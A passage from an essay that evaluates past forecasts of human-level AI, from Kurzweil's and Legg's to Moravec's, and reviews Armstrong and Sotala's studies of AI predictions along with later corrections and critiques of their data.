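Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a harder test, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. The longer interview gives judges far more chance to find a weakness, so the 2025 result does not settle the forecast.

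His hardware forecast for 2023 has failed. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but at the end of 2025 it still bought less than a hundredth of that. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2037, fourteen years later than he forecast.

Kurzweil also made many smaller predictions, which give a better test of his judgement than one distant date. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, taking them in random order. They counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

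| Assessment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers judged about 42% of the statements at least weakly true and 46% at least weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues thought the 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would be harvesting unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But nobody knows how many a well-informed guesser would have got right in 1999. A separate group of volunteers, whose assessments were less carefully controlled, judged 57% at least weakly false.

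Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored his predictions at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steady exponential progress deserves more trust than his personal judgement, since he seems not to learn from his mistakes. Hardware progress since then has also weakened the case for the model, because he relied on growth continuing to get faster.

### Legg's unusually stable date

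Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, kept the same forecast for years. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was again leaving it unchanged, with 2025 as the single most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average. He described his uncertainty with a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and has a long tail of later dates. For such a curve, measured in years from its starting point,

median = mode^(1/3) × mean^(2/3)

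where the mode is the most likely wait and the mean is the average wait. Starting from 2012, the mode is 13 years and the mean 16, so the median is about 15 years, or 2027. About half of the probability on Legg's curve has therefore passed without human-level AI. That is no embarrassment for the forecast, which also allowed for arrival in the 2030s. In an interview from the same period he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

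Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. He meant a single system that had basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple new problems. By 2019 researchers had separate programs for each of these abilities but no system that combined them. Legg correctly predicted the move toward such systems, but about three years too early. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, with one network that could describe pictures, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, though it did not process sound.

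His recent forecasts concern a lower target than his old one. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years later. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that he raised his estimate for minimal AGI to a provisional 65% in November 2026.

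Legg called "human level" a rather vague term in 2011, and it is unclear from the text whether his forecast that year referred to minimal or full AGI. His predicted date has hardly changed in fifteen years if he meant minimal AGI, but has slipped into the early 2030s if he meant full AGI.

His new target at least comes with a test. A system would have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and teams with full access to it would then have to search for months without finding a weak point. Epoch AI's results suggest where those teams might look first, but they don't show that current models would fail, because Epoch AI's staff do specialist work that most people could not do either.

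### The scores

| Forecaster | Year | Hardware | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959–1970 | No forecast | Failed |
| Moravec | 1976 | Failed, over ten years late | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Vindicated, several years early | Open until 2028 |
| Vinge | 1993 | No figure given | Missed 2023; open until 2030 |
| Moravec | 1998–1999 | Vindicated, on AI chips | Open until 2040 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Vindicated | Open until about 2033 |
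| Kurzweil | 2005 | Failed, about 14 years late | Open until 2029 |
| Legg | 2011 | No forecast | Open; a range of dates |

Cotra's 2020 forecast also cannot be judged yet, because *Biological Anchors* gives a median of 2052, but effective compute has grown much faster than she assumed. Turing's fifty-year forecast came true in 2025, about 25 years late, but it was about a conversation game rather than human-level AI.

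Forecasters who used the hardware argument carefully have predicted hardware well, but it is too early to judge their forecasts of machine intelligence. Moravec (1988), Kurzweil and Vinge all gave dates between 2028 and 2030, so those forecasts can be checked in the next few years.

If human-level AI arrives in those years, the hardware argument will deserve less credit than the three dates suggest. Moravec reached 2028 with a brain estimate of 10¹³ operations per second, and Kurzweil reached 2029 with 10¹⁶. The dates are close only because Kurzweil expected computing to get cheaper much faster, and he was wrong about that. A correct date would support his overall view of progress but not his calculation.

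### What 95 predictions have in common

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked beyond a few famous forecasters to a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

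Predictions often differed by fifty years, but they most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. One explanation is that forecasters choose such dates because they are near enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during their careers. The numbers fit that explanation, but they would look the same if many people honestly believed that AI was about twenty years away.

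Armstrong and Sotala tested 55 predictions and found that they did not fit the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They compared each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death.

They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern of waits between forecast and predicted date as the rest, and suggested that newer predictions might share the same faults. This is weak evidence, because 15 cases are too few to show the shape of a distribution reliably. A prediction could also count as failed in 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excludes nearly every long-range forecast of recent decades. The sample would be larger today, because forecasts made in 2005 that AI was 15 to 25 years away gave dates between 2020 and 2030.

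Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting argument distinguishes grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, as with Moore's law, and people predict it fairly well. Insight requires an unexpected idea. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, because nobody could predict when it would be solved. In their view, a forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is valid only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed, and many forecasters don't show this.

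In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Armstrong and Sotala were right that a forecaster in 2012 had no good way to predict the year of the proof. But their distinction between grind and insight now looks less sharp, because developers built Claude largely through what they called grind, and Claude then helped supply the insight.

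### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The database had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Its "expert authority" column marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, so an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated an expert's opinion could count as an expert.

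Five forecasters, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning only sometimes. Grace found that these duplicates made up only a little over a tenth of the data, so removing them would not have fixed the comparison.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. AGI researchers here are those who work specifically on general intelligence, and AI researchers are the rest of the field.

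| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers chose the nearer range twice as often as other AI researchers. They may have known more, but people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. He still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", so that finding from the original study held after the correction.

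### Who made the predictions

The sample has a deeper problem, which better sorting cannot solve. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same collection and found that about 70% came from just three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but the total of 65 leaves room for only 19.)

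Members of the same circle read and influence one another, so 18 forecasts from it provide much less evidence than 18 independent ones. The people who searched for predictions also worked for an institute with close ties to that circle, and Kruel published most of his interviews on a website that the institute had created. Muehlhauser suspected that people from the machine-learning community would have found quite different forecasts.

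Optimism also varied more than the scattered dates suggest. Muehlhauser puts the peak of excitement about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973, after which most researchers became wary of naming dates. A second wave in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's computing power.
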